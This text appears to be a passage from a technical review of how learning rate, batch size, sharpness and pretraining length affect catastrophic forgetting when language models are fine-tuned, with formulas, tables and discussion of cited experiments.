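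A sharp starting point can make forgetting worse in two ways. If the old loss is sharp, the same change in the weights can raise it more through the second-order term. If the new-task loss is also sharp there, fine-tuning steps overshoot more easily. Rofin and colleagues found signs of the second effect when they kept the fine-tuning rate fixed and started from copies of the model saved later and later in pretraining. With later, sharper copies, individual steps overshot more and caused more drift, as they did when the learning rate was raised.

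Calculating sharpness exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. They tested Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. The researchers also fine-tuned saved pretraining checkpoints of SmolLM3 for 500 steps each, and forgetting and feature drift jumped at the checkpoints where the learning rate began to fall.

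This would explain why a high learning rate is harmful in fine-tuning and protective in pretraining. But Rofin and colleagues call the evidence that lowering the rate causes sharpness correlational, and their one direct test counted against that claim. They resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero halfway through. Sharpness followed almost the same course in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute training text affected the result.

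### How pretraining makes a model fragile

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each copy. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a test of school science. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in 7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

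All the OLMo-1B copies came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later copies had also trained at lower rates. To separate the effect of more pretraining from that of a lower rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero by the end of every run. The models with more pretraining were still more fragile, in that the same amount of random noise, or fine-tuning at the same rate, raised their pretraining loss more. A low final learning rate therefore cannot fully explain the fragility, but longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the schedule may still have contributed.

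Their theory offers another reason, based on a simple two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$. But if random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is later added to the weights of a network of width $d$, having learned that feature raises the loss by about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning another one therefore adds more loss after the disturbance than it removed in pretraining. Larger disturbances make this happen earlier, so a high fine-tuning rate should make overtraining show up earlier, as it did in the experiments.

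Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning can offset the extra forgetting caused by longer pretraining, but only up to a point. Springer and colleagues tuned the rate of the 30-million-weight models for the best result on each new task. For four of the six tasks, the loss on the pretraining data still eventually worsened as pretraining got longer. An even lower rate could delay this, but the models would learn the new task less well.

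Watts and colleagues changed the pretraining recipe, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing copies from an existing run. In models with 60 million weights, raising the peak pretraining rate or shortening the final phase, in which the rate falls, reduced later forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Pretraining loss was lowest when this phase took 20% of the run, but the models best combined learning and retention when it took 5%, the shortest they tried. Both changes also made the models less sensitive to random noise. These results support the link between falling rates and fragility that Rofin and colleagues could not confirm in SmolLM3, although the models Watts and colleagues used were far smaller.

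They also tried a method designed to avoid sharp regions, called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each SAM step has three parts:

1. Calculate the gradient and move the weights a short distance uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
2. Calculate the gradient again at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient there.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) updates the weights using a second gradient, computed a short distance uphill from the current weights. A narrow valley has steep sides close to its floor, so this gradient is large there and pushes the weights out. SAM roughly doubles the computation per step. In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. With SAM, the pretraining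 loss was also less curved in the direction the weights moved during fine-tuning, as it should be if lower curvature explains the smaller rise.

Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM only for a final 50 billion. Compared with the usual recipe, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath's mathematics problems and by 35% after Tülu 3, again at matched fine-tuning loss. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory, the model trained with SAM also lost 40% fewer benchmark points. Rounding involves no further training, so that improvement must come from weights that tolerate disturbance better. However, SAM brought no improvement after fine-tuning on texts about music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why.

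### A bound based on probabilities

Lin and colleagues leave the weights aside and reason about the probabilities a model assigns to the next token. In their simplified picture, each update moves these probabilities part of the way towards those in the new data:

$$q_{\text{next}}(a) \propto q(a)^{1-\lambda}\; p(a)^{\lambda}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the model's current probability for token $a$, $p(a)$ is the target probability, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the step. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 10% when the target is 90%. A step with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the model's probability to about 15%, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises it to 50%.

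For a fixed improvement $\Delta_\star$ on the new data, they prove that

$$\text{rise in old loss} \;\leq\; k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2\, \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce the second part of the bound. They do nothing to the first part, which grows with the amount learned, so the bound also implies diminishing returns from lowering the learning rate.

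A second theorem concerns hard tokens, which are tokens in the training answers that the model considers unlikely. For a given tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example. If answers that consist only of a label have a quarter as many hard tokens as answers with written reasoning, they should allow steps twice as large. The theorem formalizes Lin and colleagues' explanation for the label-only results in the shopping experiments. They also tried giving hard tokens less weight in the loss. At the higher of the two learning rates they used on MedCalc, this raised the average general score of three models from 38% to 50% and lowered MedCalc accuracy by less than two points, which is consistent with hard tokens causing much of the damage.

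The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The update rule approximates SFT only when each step changes the probabilities very little, which excludes the high learning rates at which forgetting becomes catastrophic. The proofs also assume that only a small fraction of tokens are hard, and that an update aimed at those tokens has only a small, controlled effect on all the others. Forgetting consists largely of such side effects, so this last assumption takes for granted part of what needs explaining. Finally, a lower ceiling on the old loss doesn't guarantee that the loss itself is lower.

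### Distance and capacity

Joshi and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved did not noticeably distinguish the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not, although the simplest explanation for the forgetting is that a high learning rate moves the weights further. They measured the movement in absolute terms and relative to the weights' original size, using the sum of all the changes, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any single weight. The loss on the new task did not noticeably distinguish the runs either. They wanted a warning sign during training that would save them from testing nine categories of old tasks after every run.

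Joshi and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so they may have missed a modest difference. But forgetting ranged from almost nothing to more than 12 points, so a sizeable effect of distance alone should have been visible. The result fits better with the second-order formula, in which the direction of the weight change matters as well as its length. It also fits better with feature drift, since weight changes of equal length can alter a model's representations by very different amounts. Measuring curvature and drift in the same runs would test both ideas, but Joshi and colleagues measured neither.

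Marek and colleagues argue that some forgetting is unavoidable at any learning rate, because a model can store only so much. Earlier estimates of the limit for language models are two to four bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million weights. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, which should leave it nearly full. When they trained small models on English and Spanish together until the loss stopped improving, the models could not reach a low loss in both languages at once. That experiment involved no fine-tuning, so the size of the fine-tuning steps cannot be the reason.

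They then fine-tuned pretrained models on Spanish and added a penalty for changing predictions on English text. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target Spanish loss, but with severe forgetting. With a strong one, the small and heavily pretrained models kept their English but failed to reach the target within 100 epochs. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same English loss.

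Capacity does not explain most of the differences between learning rates. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the same 7B model learned almost as much chemistry with 1.4 points of forgetting as with 8.5, so it evidently had room for both the chemistry and most of what it forgot at the worse setting. Capacity also does not fully explain why heavily pretrained models are fragile. Watts and colleagues compared models of equal size and equal pretraining loss, which had presumably stored similar amounts, and those pretrained with SAM still forgot less. Limited capacity probably matters most for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run, some on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

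## What batch size does to forgetting

With the number of epochs fixed, a larger batch gives less noisy gradients and fewer steps, both of which might help the model keep its old abilities. But people who increase the batch size often raise the learning rate to compensate for taking fewer steps, and a higher rate puts those abilities at risk.

### What a larger batch changes

If the gradients of individual examples for a single weight have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gradient of a batch of $B$ randomly chosen examples has the same average and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the gradient noise. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ and the noise follows a bell curve, the gradient has the wrong sign in about 34% of batches of 16 and 21% of batches of 64.

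The price is a shorter run, and so a smaller summed learning rate. With the usual schedule it is

$$\text{summed learning rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\text{peak}} \times \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{B}$$

With a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the learning rates over two epochs of the Science data sum to 0.0017 at batch size 16 and 0.0004 at batch size 64. Unless the learning rate is adjusted, the weights can move only about a quarter as far with the larger batch.

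Adam's averaging window, counted in examples, also grows with the batch unless someone adjusts $\beta_2$, the fraction of the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps at each step. In their 2025 work on small batches, Marek and colleagues propose holding the half-life of this average constant when it is measured in tokens instead of steps. If examples have the same average length, their rule is

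$$\beta_2^{\text{new}} = \left(\beta_2^{\text{old}}\right)^{B_{\text{new}}/B_{\text{old}}}$$

A run that uses the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999 at batch size 16 should use 0.996 at batch size 64. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on competition mathematics with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ at batch size 16 and raised it to 0.997 at batch size 1. They found that this let them train on one example at a time, but they tested the models only on mathematics.

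How much the rule matters in fine-tuning depends on the starting value. At 0.999, the half-life is twice the length of the Science run at batch size 16, so the average covers most of what the run has seen so far at either batch size. At 0.95, a common choice for language models, the half-life is 13.5 steps, or about 220 examples at batch size 16 and 860 at 64. Runs at these two batch sizes therefore average over different amounts of data, which could partly explain a difference in forgetting.

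### How far to raise the learning rate

People who enlarge the batch usually want the model to learn as much from the same data as before. Under the linear scaling rule for plain SGD, they multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Two steps at batch size 16 with learning rate $\eta$ change the weights by $-\eta(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients. If the first step hardly alters the second gradient, one step at batch size 32 with learning rate $2\eta$ makes nearly the same change, because its gradient is close to the average of $g_1$ and $g_2$. A run that uses a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ at batch size 16 would need $4 \times 10^{-5}$ at 64. The argument fails when steps are long enough for the gradient to change along the way, which is also when they overshoot.

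Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, so the rescaled gradient consists of a systematic part, $\mu\sqrt{B}/\sigma$, and random noise of size 1. A run over $N$ examples takes $N/B$ steps. The systematic part adds up in proportion to the number of steps, and the random part in proportion to its square root:

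$$\text{systematic movement} \approx \eta \cdot \frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{\mu\sqrt{B}}{\sigma} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}} \cdot \frac{N\mu}{\sigma}$$

$$\text{random movement} \approx \eta\sqrt{\frac{N}{B}} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}} \cdot \sqrt{N}$$

Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. Someone who quadruples the batch should therefore follow the square-root rule and double the learning rate, from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in the same example.

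Marek and colleagues found that even the square-root rule raises the learning rate too much. They pretrained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens of web text at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and searched for the best learning rate and averaging settings at each. Between batch sizes 1 and 1,024, the square-root rule would multiply the rate by 32, but multiplying it by about 3 worked better. If the best rate grows as a power of the batch size, quadrupling the batch size multiplies the best rate by only about 1.25.

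The rules have very different consequences for the summed learning rate. Starting from batch size 16 and a rate of $10^{-5}$, and keeping the number of epochs fixed, they give:

| Way of setting the rate | Rate at batch size 64 | Summed learning rate, relative to batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
| Growth measured by Marek and colleagues | about $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 0.31 |
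| Square-root rule | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.5 |
| Linear rule | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |

All of these rules are meant to help a model learn well, and none accounts for what it forgets. The linear rule preserves the summed learning rate but makes each step four times as long. The longer steps are harmless if forgetting depends on the sum, but they could make forgetting worse if it depends on the length of individual steps.

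In the same pretraining experiments, the model trained at batch size 1 reached nearly its best loss at every learning rate tried, whereas at large batch sizes the loss rose sharply when the rate was away from its best value. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches need longer steps because there are fewer of them, and that the gradient predicts the loss poorly far from the current weights. A wide range of acceptable rates would be useful in fine-tuning because it leaves room to choose a low one. But the experiments measured loss on the text being learned, so they give no direct evidence about forgetting.

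### Forgetting that follows the summed learning rate

The best evidence that the sum matters comes from a search system. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained language models to turn a query such as "nyt connections" into a two-token code for the web page that users want. The models learn an enormous number of query–page pairs, and what they learn early in training can fade as they learn more. For a pair seen at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, Xu and colleagues add up the learning rate of all the later steps:

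$$\Lambda = \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \eta_s$$

$\Lambda$ is large for pairs seen near the beginning of the run and small for those seen near the end. Because the pairs come in random order, early ones are no harder on average than late ones, so any difference in how well the model remembers them must come from when it saw them.

The batch-size experiment used 32 million pages and showed the model each pair twice. The original batch held about 18,000 examples. The researchers retrained a model with 0.6 billion weights using batches half to four times that size, and one with 4 billion weights using batches twice that size. In one set of runs, they scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. A run with four times the batch size then took a quarter as many steps at four times the learning rate, so a pair at a given place in the data had the same $\Lambda$ in every run.

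Xu and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the loss on the first token of each page's code. They then compared this improvement for early pairs ($\Lambda$ of about 0.2) and late pairs ($\Lambda$ of about 0.035). In the smaller model, the improvement for early pairs was 67% to 72% of that for late pairs, whatever the batch size. In the larger model, it was 65% or 66%. If forgetting had depended on the number of steps, early pairs should have been remembered noticeably better in the runs with large batches, which had fewer steps. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to Adam, whose step length depends roughly on the learning rate, whatever the batch size.

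Two other results support them. During the training of their largest system, about 5,900 steps followed some pairs, but the $\Lambda$ for those pairs was only 0.30 because the learning rate was falling. The model retained these pairs as well as it retained later ones. In another comparison, they quadrupled the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million. Among pairs with similar amounts of later training, the model retained at least as much with the larger set, so adding pages did not seem to make it forget more of the others.

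For this task, larger batches with a proportionally higher learning rate also improved learning, without making the models forget what they had learned any faster. With double the batch size, the 4-billion-weight model ranked the right page first for 43.5% of trained queries, up from 37.9%. With quadruple the batch size, the smaller model rose from 20.5% to 22.9%. When the learning rate stayed the same, models trained with larger batches did worse than the original.

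This is a different kind of forgetting from a drop in prior capabilities. A model retains a query–page pair it has seen twice much less securely than its ability to follow instructions, which it has practised on many examples. The batches were also hundreds of times larger than those in most fine-tuning experiments. The result still agrees with the English-to-Spanish experiments on small models, in which only the summed learning rate mattered once the rate was low enough.

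### Batch sizes in ordinary fine-tuning

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out to examine how learning rate and batch size affect forgetting when a model is fine-tuned twice, but they report results only for learning rate. They trained Llama 2 7B for 100 steps on each of two tasks, such as recognising toxic statements and answering school science questions. A higher learning rate in the second round caused more forgetting of the first task.

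Their paper also gives two batch sizes for one set of runs, a "batch size" of 16 and a "global batch size" of 128. The global figure normally counts all the examples used in one update across all processors. The dataset has about 2,240 examples, so 100 steps amount to less than one epoch at 16 and nearly six at 128. A reader who uses the wrong figure will badly misjudge how many passes the run made through the data.

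Joshi and colleagues provide much better evidence with their sweep of Qwen2.5-7B. At learning rates too low to cause catastrophic forgetting, batch size 16 generally improved performance on the new task at least as much as 32 and 64 did, without causing more forgetting. They attribute the better learning to the larger number of steps. They also tried each task's most promising learning rate from batch size 16 at batch size 32, but this did not improve the balance of gain and forgetting on any of the three tasks.

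These results are evidence against the idea that the summed learning rate fully explains forgetting. At the same peak rate and number of epochs, a run at batch size 16 has four times the sum of a run at 64, so if the sum alone determined forgetting, the smaller batch should have caused more of it. The test is weak, however, because all the runs below the critical rate forget little, and a difference of about a point would be hard to distinguish from the variation across nine categories.

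Above the critical learning rate, the effect of batch size is less clear. Joshi and colleagues suggest that large batches can help stabilise aggressive updates, which is plausible because a long step does more harm when it follows a noisy gradient. But in their results, the effect of batch size at these rates varied by task, and it differed between SFT and the method in which the model learns from its own answers. They found no batch size that made a high learning rate safe.

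*Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja and colleagues, 2025) instead favours larger batches with lower learning rates. Both changes reduce the summed learning rate when the number of epochs is fixed, and the lower rate also shortens each step, so the combination might well cause little forgetting. But if it does, the low rate could be responsible for most of the benefit. Joshi and colleagues' sweep suggests that, once the rate is low, a large batch mainly leaves the model fewer steps in which to learn the new task.

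### A toy experiment with another definition of forgetting

One experiment found a clear benefit from larger batches, but it used an unusual definition of forgetting. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner forgets if training on its own predictions changes what it predicts. Those predictions contain nothing new to the learner, so any average change must be a loss.

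To measure this, they pause training and make several copies of the model. Each copy trains for $k$ more steps on target answers drawn at random from the model's own predictions. They then average the copies' predictions and calculate how far the result, $q_k^*$, diverges from the original prediction $q$:

$$\Gamma_k = D\left(q \,\Vert\, q_k^*\right)$$

A value of zero means no forgetting. A learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, provably always scores zero.

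Sanati and colleagues applied the measure to a small neural network that learns a wave-shaped curve from 40 data points. Larger batches reduced forgetting and made the training loss fall faster. The reduction in forgetting levelled off at a batch size of about 10, a quarter of the data.

The definition largely explains this result. With small batches, randomly drawn targets push the copies in different directions, and averaging their scattered predictions gives a broader distribution than the original. The measure therefore counts this scatter as forgetting, even if the copies are right on average. Every copy also takes the same number of steps, so copies with larger batches see more data. The experiment is good evidence that larger batches make individual updates less erratic, which matters for the variance between runs. But the network had no earlier skills to lose, so the experiment cannot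 show whether larger batches protect a language model's prior capabilities.

### Runs that changed both settings

Joshi and colleagues also reran settings based on earlier studies that had reported severe forgetting, then changed only the learning rate and batch size to look for settings that caused less of it. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU but lost 33.0 points on five other tests. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and improved slightly on the other tests. All five of those tests require free-form replies, the kind of task that high learning rates damage most.

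At equal epochs and with the same schedule, the summed learning rate is proportional to the peak rate divided by the batch size:

$$\frac{10^{-5}/16}{5 \times 10^{-5}/128} = \frac{6.25 \times 10^{-7}}{3.91 \times 10^{-7}} = 1.6$$

The run that forgot nothing therefore had a summed learning rate 1.6 times as large as the run that lost 33 points.

On ToolUse, Qwen2.5-7B gained 26.1 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 64, and 25.1 points at $10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 16. Its average over six older abilities fell by 10.7 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Here the gentler run had the smaller sum, but only slightly:

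$$\frac{10^{-5}/16}{5 \times 10^{-5}/64} = \frac{6.25 \times 10^{-7}}{7.81 \times 10^{-7}} = 0.8$$

Forgetting fell by almost nine-tenths when the summed learning rate fell by a fifth. At the higher rate, the damage was very uneven. Instruction following fell from 73.3% to 40.1% and programming from 64.0% to 47.4%, while MMLU fell by just over a point.

Joshi and colleagues report three more pairs of runs, one with the same Llama model and two with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions. Gains and forgetting are in percentage points, and the last column shows the summed learning rate of the low-rate run divided by that of the high-rate run.

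| Model and task taught | High-rate run: rate, batch | Gain | Forgetting | Low-rate run: rate, batch | Gain | Forgetting | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | 9.3 | 33.0 | $10^{-5}$, 16 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | 22.6 | 25.9 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | $10^{-4}$, 128 | 4.3 | 24.0 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
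| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | $10^{-4}$, 128 | 26.3 | 20.8 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolUse | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 64 | 26.1 | 10.7 | $10^{-5}$, 16 | 25.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

In three of the five pairs, the run with the larger summed learning rate forgot far less, so this sum cannot be the only cause of forgetting or the main cause of these differences.

The sum only limits how far the weights can move. Noisy gradients partly cancel out, so a run with small batches may move its weights less than its sum suggests. In the noise-dominated case behind the square-root rule, distance is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. By that estimate, the low-rate run on MMLU with the 8B model moved its weights about 0.57 times as far as the high-rate run. If the old loss grows with the square of the distance, it should have risen about a third as much. Accuracy does not have to follow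 loss in proportion, but a difference between 33 points and none is hard to explain by distance. The distances that Joshi and colleagues measured in their own sweep also did not distinguish the runs that forgot catastrophically from the rest.

The length of individual steps seems to explain severe forgetting better than the summed learning rate does. In every pair, the run with severe forgetting used a learning rate five or ten times as high. Based on Rofin and colleagues' results, we would expect the higher rate to cause more overshooting and more feature drift for the same progress on the new task. The summed learning rate may still determine the slower forgetting that remains when steps are short.

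The difference in summed learning rates also suggests two processes. The sum was only about 0.003 in the high-rate run on ToolUse. In the search system, pairs generally stayed among the model's top ten answers until $\Lambda$ reached about 0.29, nearly a hundred times as much. Instruction-following fell by 33 points after very little training, so it probably wasn't lost gradually, as a rarely seen web address would be. A sudden shift in how the model answers would better fit this drop, and that kind of shift can hide knowledge without erasing it.

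Xu and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate of their smaller model, to $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, without making old pairs fade faster for a given $\Lambda$, and it is unclear why. The model had just learned the same kind of task at a peak rate of $10^{-4}$, so it may have settled in a region where long steps do little harm. The models that Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned, by contrast, had to switch to a new task. The much larger batches may also have helped by making long steps less noisy. Neither explanation has direct support, and testing them would require measuring prior capabilities and newly learned items in the same runs.

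The five pairs cannot show the effect of batch size alone, because the learning rate also changes in every pair. The results would look much the same if batch size had no effect, if small batches protected old abilities, or if small batches did some harm that was outweighed by the benefit of the lower learning rate. For the MMLU experiment with the 8B model, separating these possibilities would take two more runs, one at $10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 128 and one at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 16.

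For ToolUse, the sweep of 21 settings includes both missing combinations. At $10^{-5}$, which is below the critical rate, retention was not clearly better with a batch size of 64 than with 16. Lowering the rate would therefore have prevented most of the forgetting in the ToolUse pair even without a smaller batch. The smaller batch mainly helped the model learn the task at that low rate.

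## The argument that larger batches reduce variance

A common argument for large batches is that they make training less erratic, so that less goes wrong by accident. It has three premises:

1. The gradient of a larger batch contains less noise.
2. Less noisy steps lead to final weights that vary less from run to run.
3. Models whose weights vary less also behave more alike, and lose fewer old abilities by accident.

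Larger batches do reduce the variance of the gradients, and this is easy to prove. Whether this reduction also makes the final weights vary less between runs depends on the length of the run, the learning rate and the amount of data. Simplified models of training, which replace a real run with a few lines of algebra, show when the final weights do vary less.

### Three meanings of variance

People use the word "variance" for three different quantities in this argument:

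- **Noise in one gradient estimate** is how much the gradient would change if the algorithm drew a different batch at the same weights.
- **Spread of the final weights** is how far apart the weights end up when someone repeats a run with different random seeds. In full fine-tuning, a new seed mainly changes the order of the examples, and therefore which of them share a batch.
- **Spread of behaviour** is how much the finished models differ in their answers or test scores.

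Reducing the noise in training steps need not reduce the differences between runs' final weights, and reducing those need not reduce differences in behaviour. Noise in separate steps can cancel over a run, so noisy runs may still end at the same weights. Two models with different weights can also behave alike. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that a network's hidden units can be swapped without changing what it computes. That matters less for fine-tuned copies of a single model, which start from identical weights, but their weights can still differ in directions that hardly affect their outputs. A small difference in a sensitive direction can change many answers.

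None of these quantities measures forgetting. If ten runs each lost exactly eight points on tests of prior capabilities, the variance between them would be zero.

### Noise in one batch

As before, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the individual examples' gradients for a single weight. If the algorithm draws $B$ examples independently, their variances add up to $B\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $B$ to get the average divides its variance by $B^2$:

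$$\text{Var}(g) = \frac{B\sigma^2}{B^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

Most training programs shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch, so the draws are not quite independent. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that the variance is then proportional to $1/B - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the dataset, so it is zero when the batch contains the whole dataset. For a batch of 64 from the 2,674 Science examples, the variance is only 2.4% lower than with independent draws.

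### One pass over the data

Now suppose that the weights move so little during one epoch that the gradient of each example stays nearly constant. This is a simplified model, and it is most accurate at low learning rates. With plain SGD, the total change in the weights is

$$\Delta = -\eta \sum_{k=1}^{N/B} \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} \nabla \ell_i = -\frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_i$$

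Every example belongs to exactly one batch, so the sum over the batches equals the sum over all the examples, regardless of the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds therefore reach the same weights, whether the batch size is 16 or 64, even though their individual steps are noisy. If one batch raises a weight too much, the remaining examples must on average raise it less, and the errors cancel by the end of the epoch.

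Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reach a related result for SGD with momentum on a quadratic loss. They calculate that training in epochs makes the noise anti-correlated over time, so an error in one direction tends to be followed by errors in the opposite direction. Many analyses of SGD miss this because they assume the noise is independent at each step.

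In the one-pass formula, the batch size matters only through $\eta/B$, so the linear scaling rule leaves the result unchanged.

One source of randomness does survive the epoch: which examples the developer happened to collect. If the $N$ examples are a random sample of all the examples that could teach the task, the sum of their gradients has an average of $N\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}\sigma$. Training multiplies both by $\eta/B$, so

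$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{(\eta/B)\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}{(\eta/B)\,N\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

The ratio of noise to signal depends on the amount of data, not on the batch size or the learning rate. Suppose the noise in one example's gradient is ten times the signal. After one epoch on the 2,674 Science examples, the ratio is $10/\sqrt{2674}$, or about 0.19, whether the run takes 167 steps at batch size 16 or 42 steps at batch size 64.

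The result changes when the comparison fixes the number of steps, $K$, because a run then sees $KB$ examples:

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{KB}}$$

For a fixed number of steps, the ratio of noise to signal falls as one over the square root of the batch size. A run of 167 steps at batch size 128 uses eight times as much data as one at batch size 16, which lowers the ratio from 0.19 to about 0.07. The improvement comes from the additional data and requires that those data be new. Going over the same 2,674 examples eight times multiplies both the signal and the noise by eight, so the ratio stays at 0.19.

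### When the order matters

Real gradients do change during an epoch, and this brings the order of the data back in. Take two batches, $a$ and $b$, with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ at the starting weights and Hessians $H_a$ and $H_b$. After a step on $a$, the gradient of $b$ has changed by about $-\eta H_b g_a$. The difference between training on $a$ first and training on $b$ first is therefore

$$\theta_{ab} - \theta_{ba} \approx \eta^2 \left(H_b\, g_a - H_a\, g_b\right)$$

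Over a whole epoch, the part of the weight change that depends on the order of the examples is $(\eta/B)^2$ times a sum over pairs of examples in different batches. That sum hardly depends on the batch size as long as each batch is a small part of the dataset. Quadrupling the batch size at the same learning rate therefore shrinks the total change in the weights to a quarter and the effect of order to about a sixteenth. Relative to how much the model has learned, runs with different orders vary about a quarter as much.

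Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate does reduce run-to-run variance, but in this approximation, a quarter of the learning rate at the original batch size would have the same effect, including the same loss of learning. If the learning rate instead rises in proportion to the batch size, the effect of data order stays about the same. The approximation fails at high learning rates, where the gradients change too much for a single correction to describe them.

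### What Adam changes

Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, analyse a simplified case with a constant average gradient, bell-curve noise and no momentum. If the algorithm averages squared gradients over enough steps, the typical size settles near $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B}$, and the change over one epoch is

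$$\Delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B}} \sum_{k=1}^{N/B} g_k$$

Every gradient has the same divisor, so the order again has no effect and the ratio of noise to signal is still $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{N})$. Only the distance travelled changes. When noise dominates the batch gradient, that distance depends on $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, as in the square-root rule.

However, the divisor is unsteady at the start of a run. At the first step, Adam has only one gradient to work from, so it divides that gradient by its own size and moves every weight by the full learning rate, even when the evidence for the direction is weak. Early batches can therefore have an outsized influence on the final weights. A larger batch helps because its gradient is more likely to give the right direction. Warmup also helps by making the first steps very short.

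This simplified picture is not enough to choose a learning rate for Adam. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (2024) reports that the best rate for Adam-style algorithms rises and then falls as the batch size grows. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares hundreds of complete scaling rules in two training settings and finds none that is best in both.

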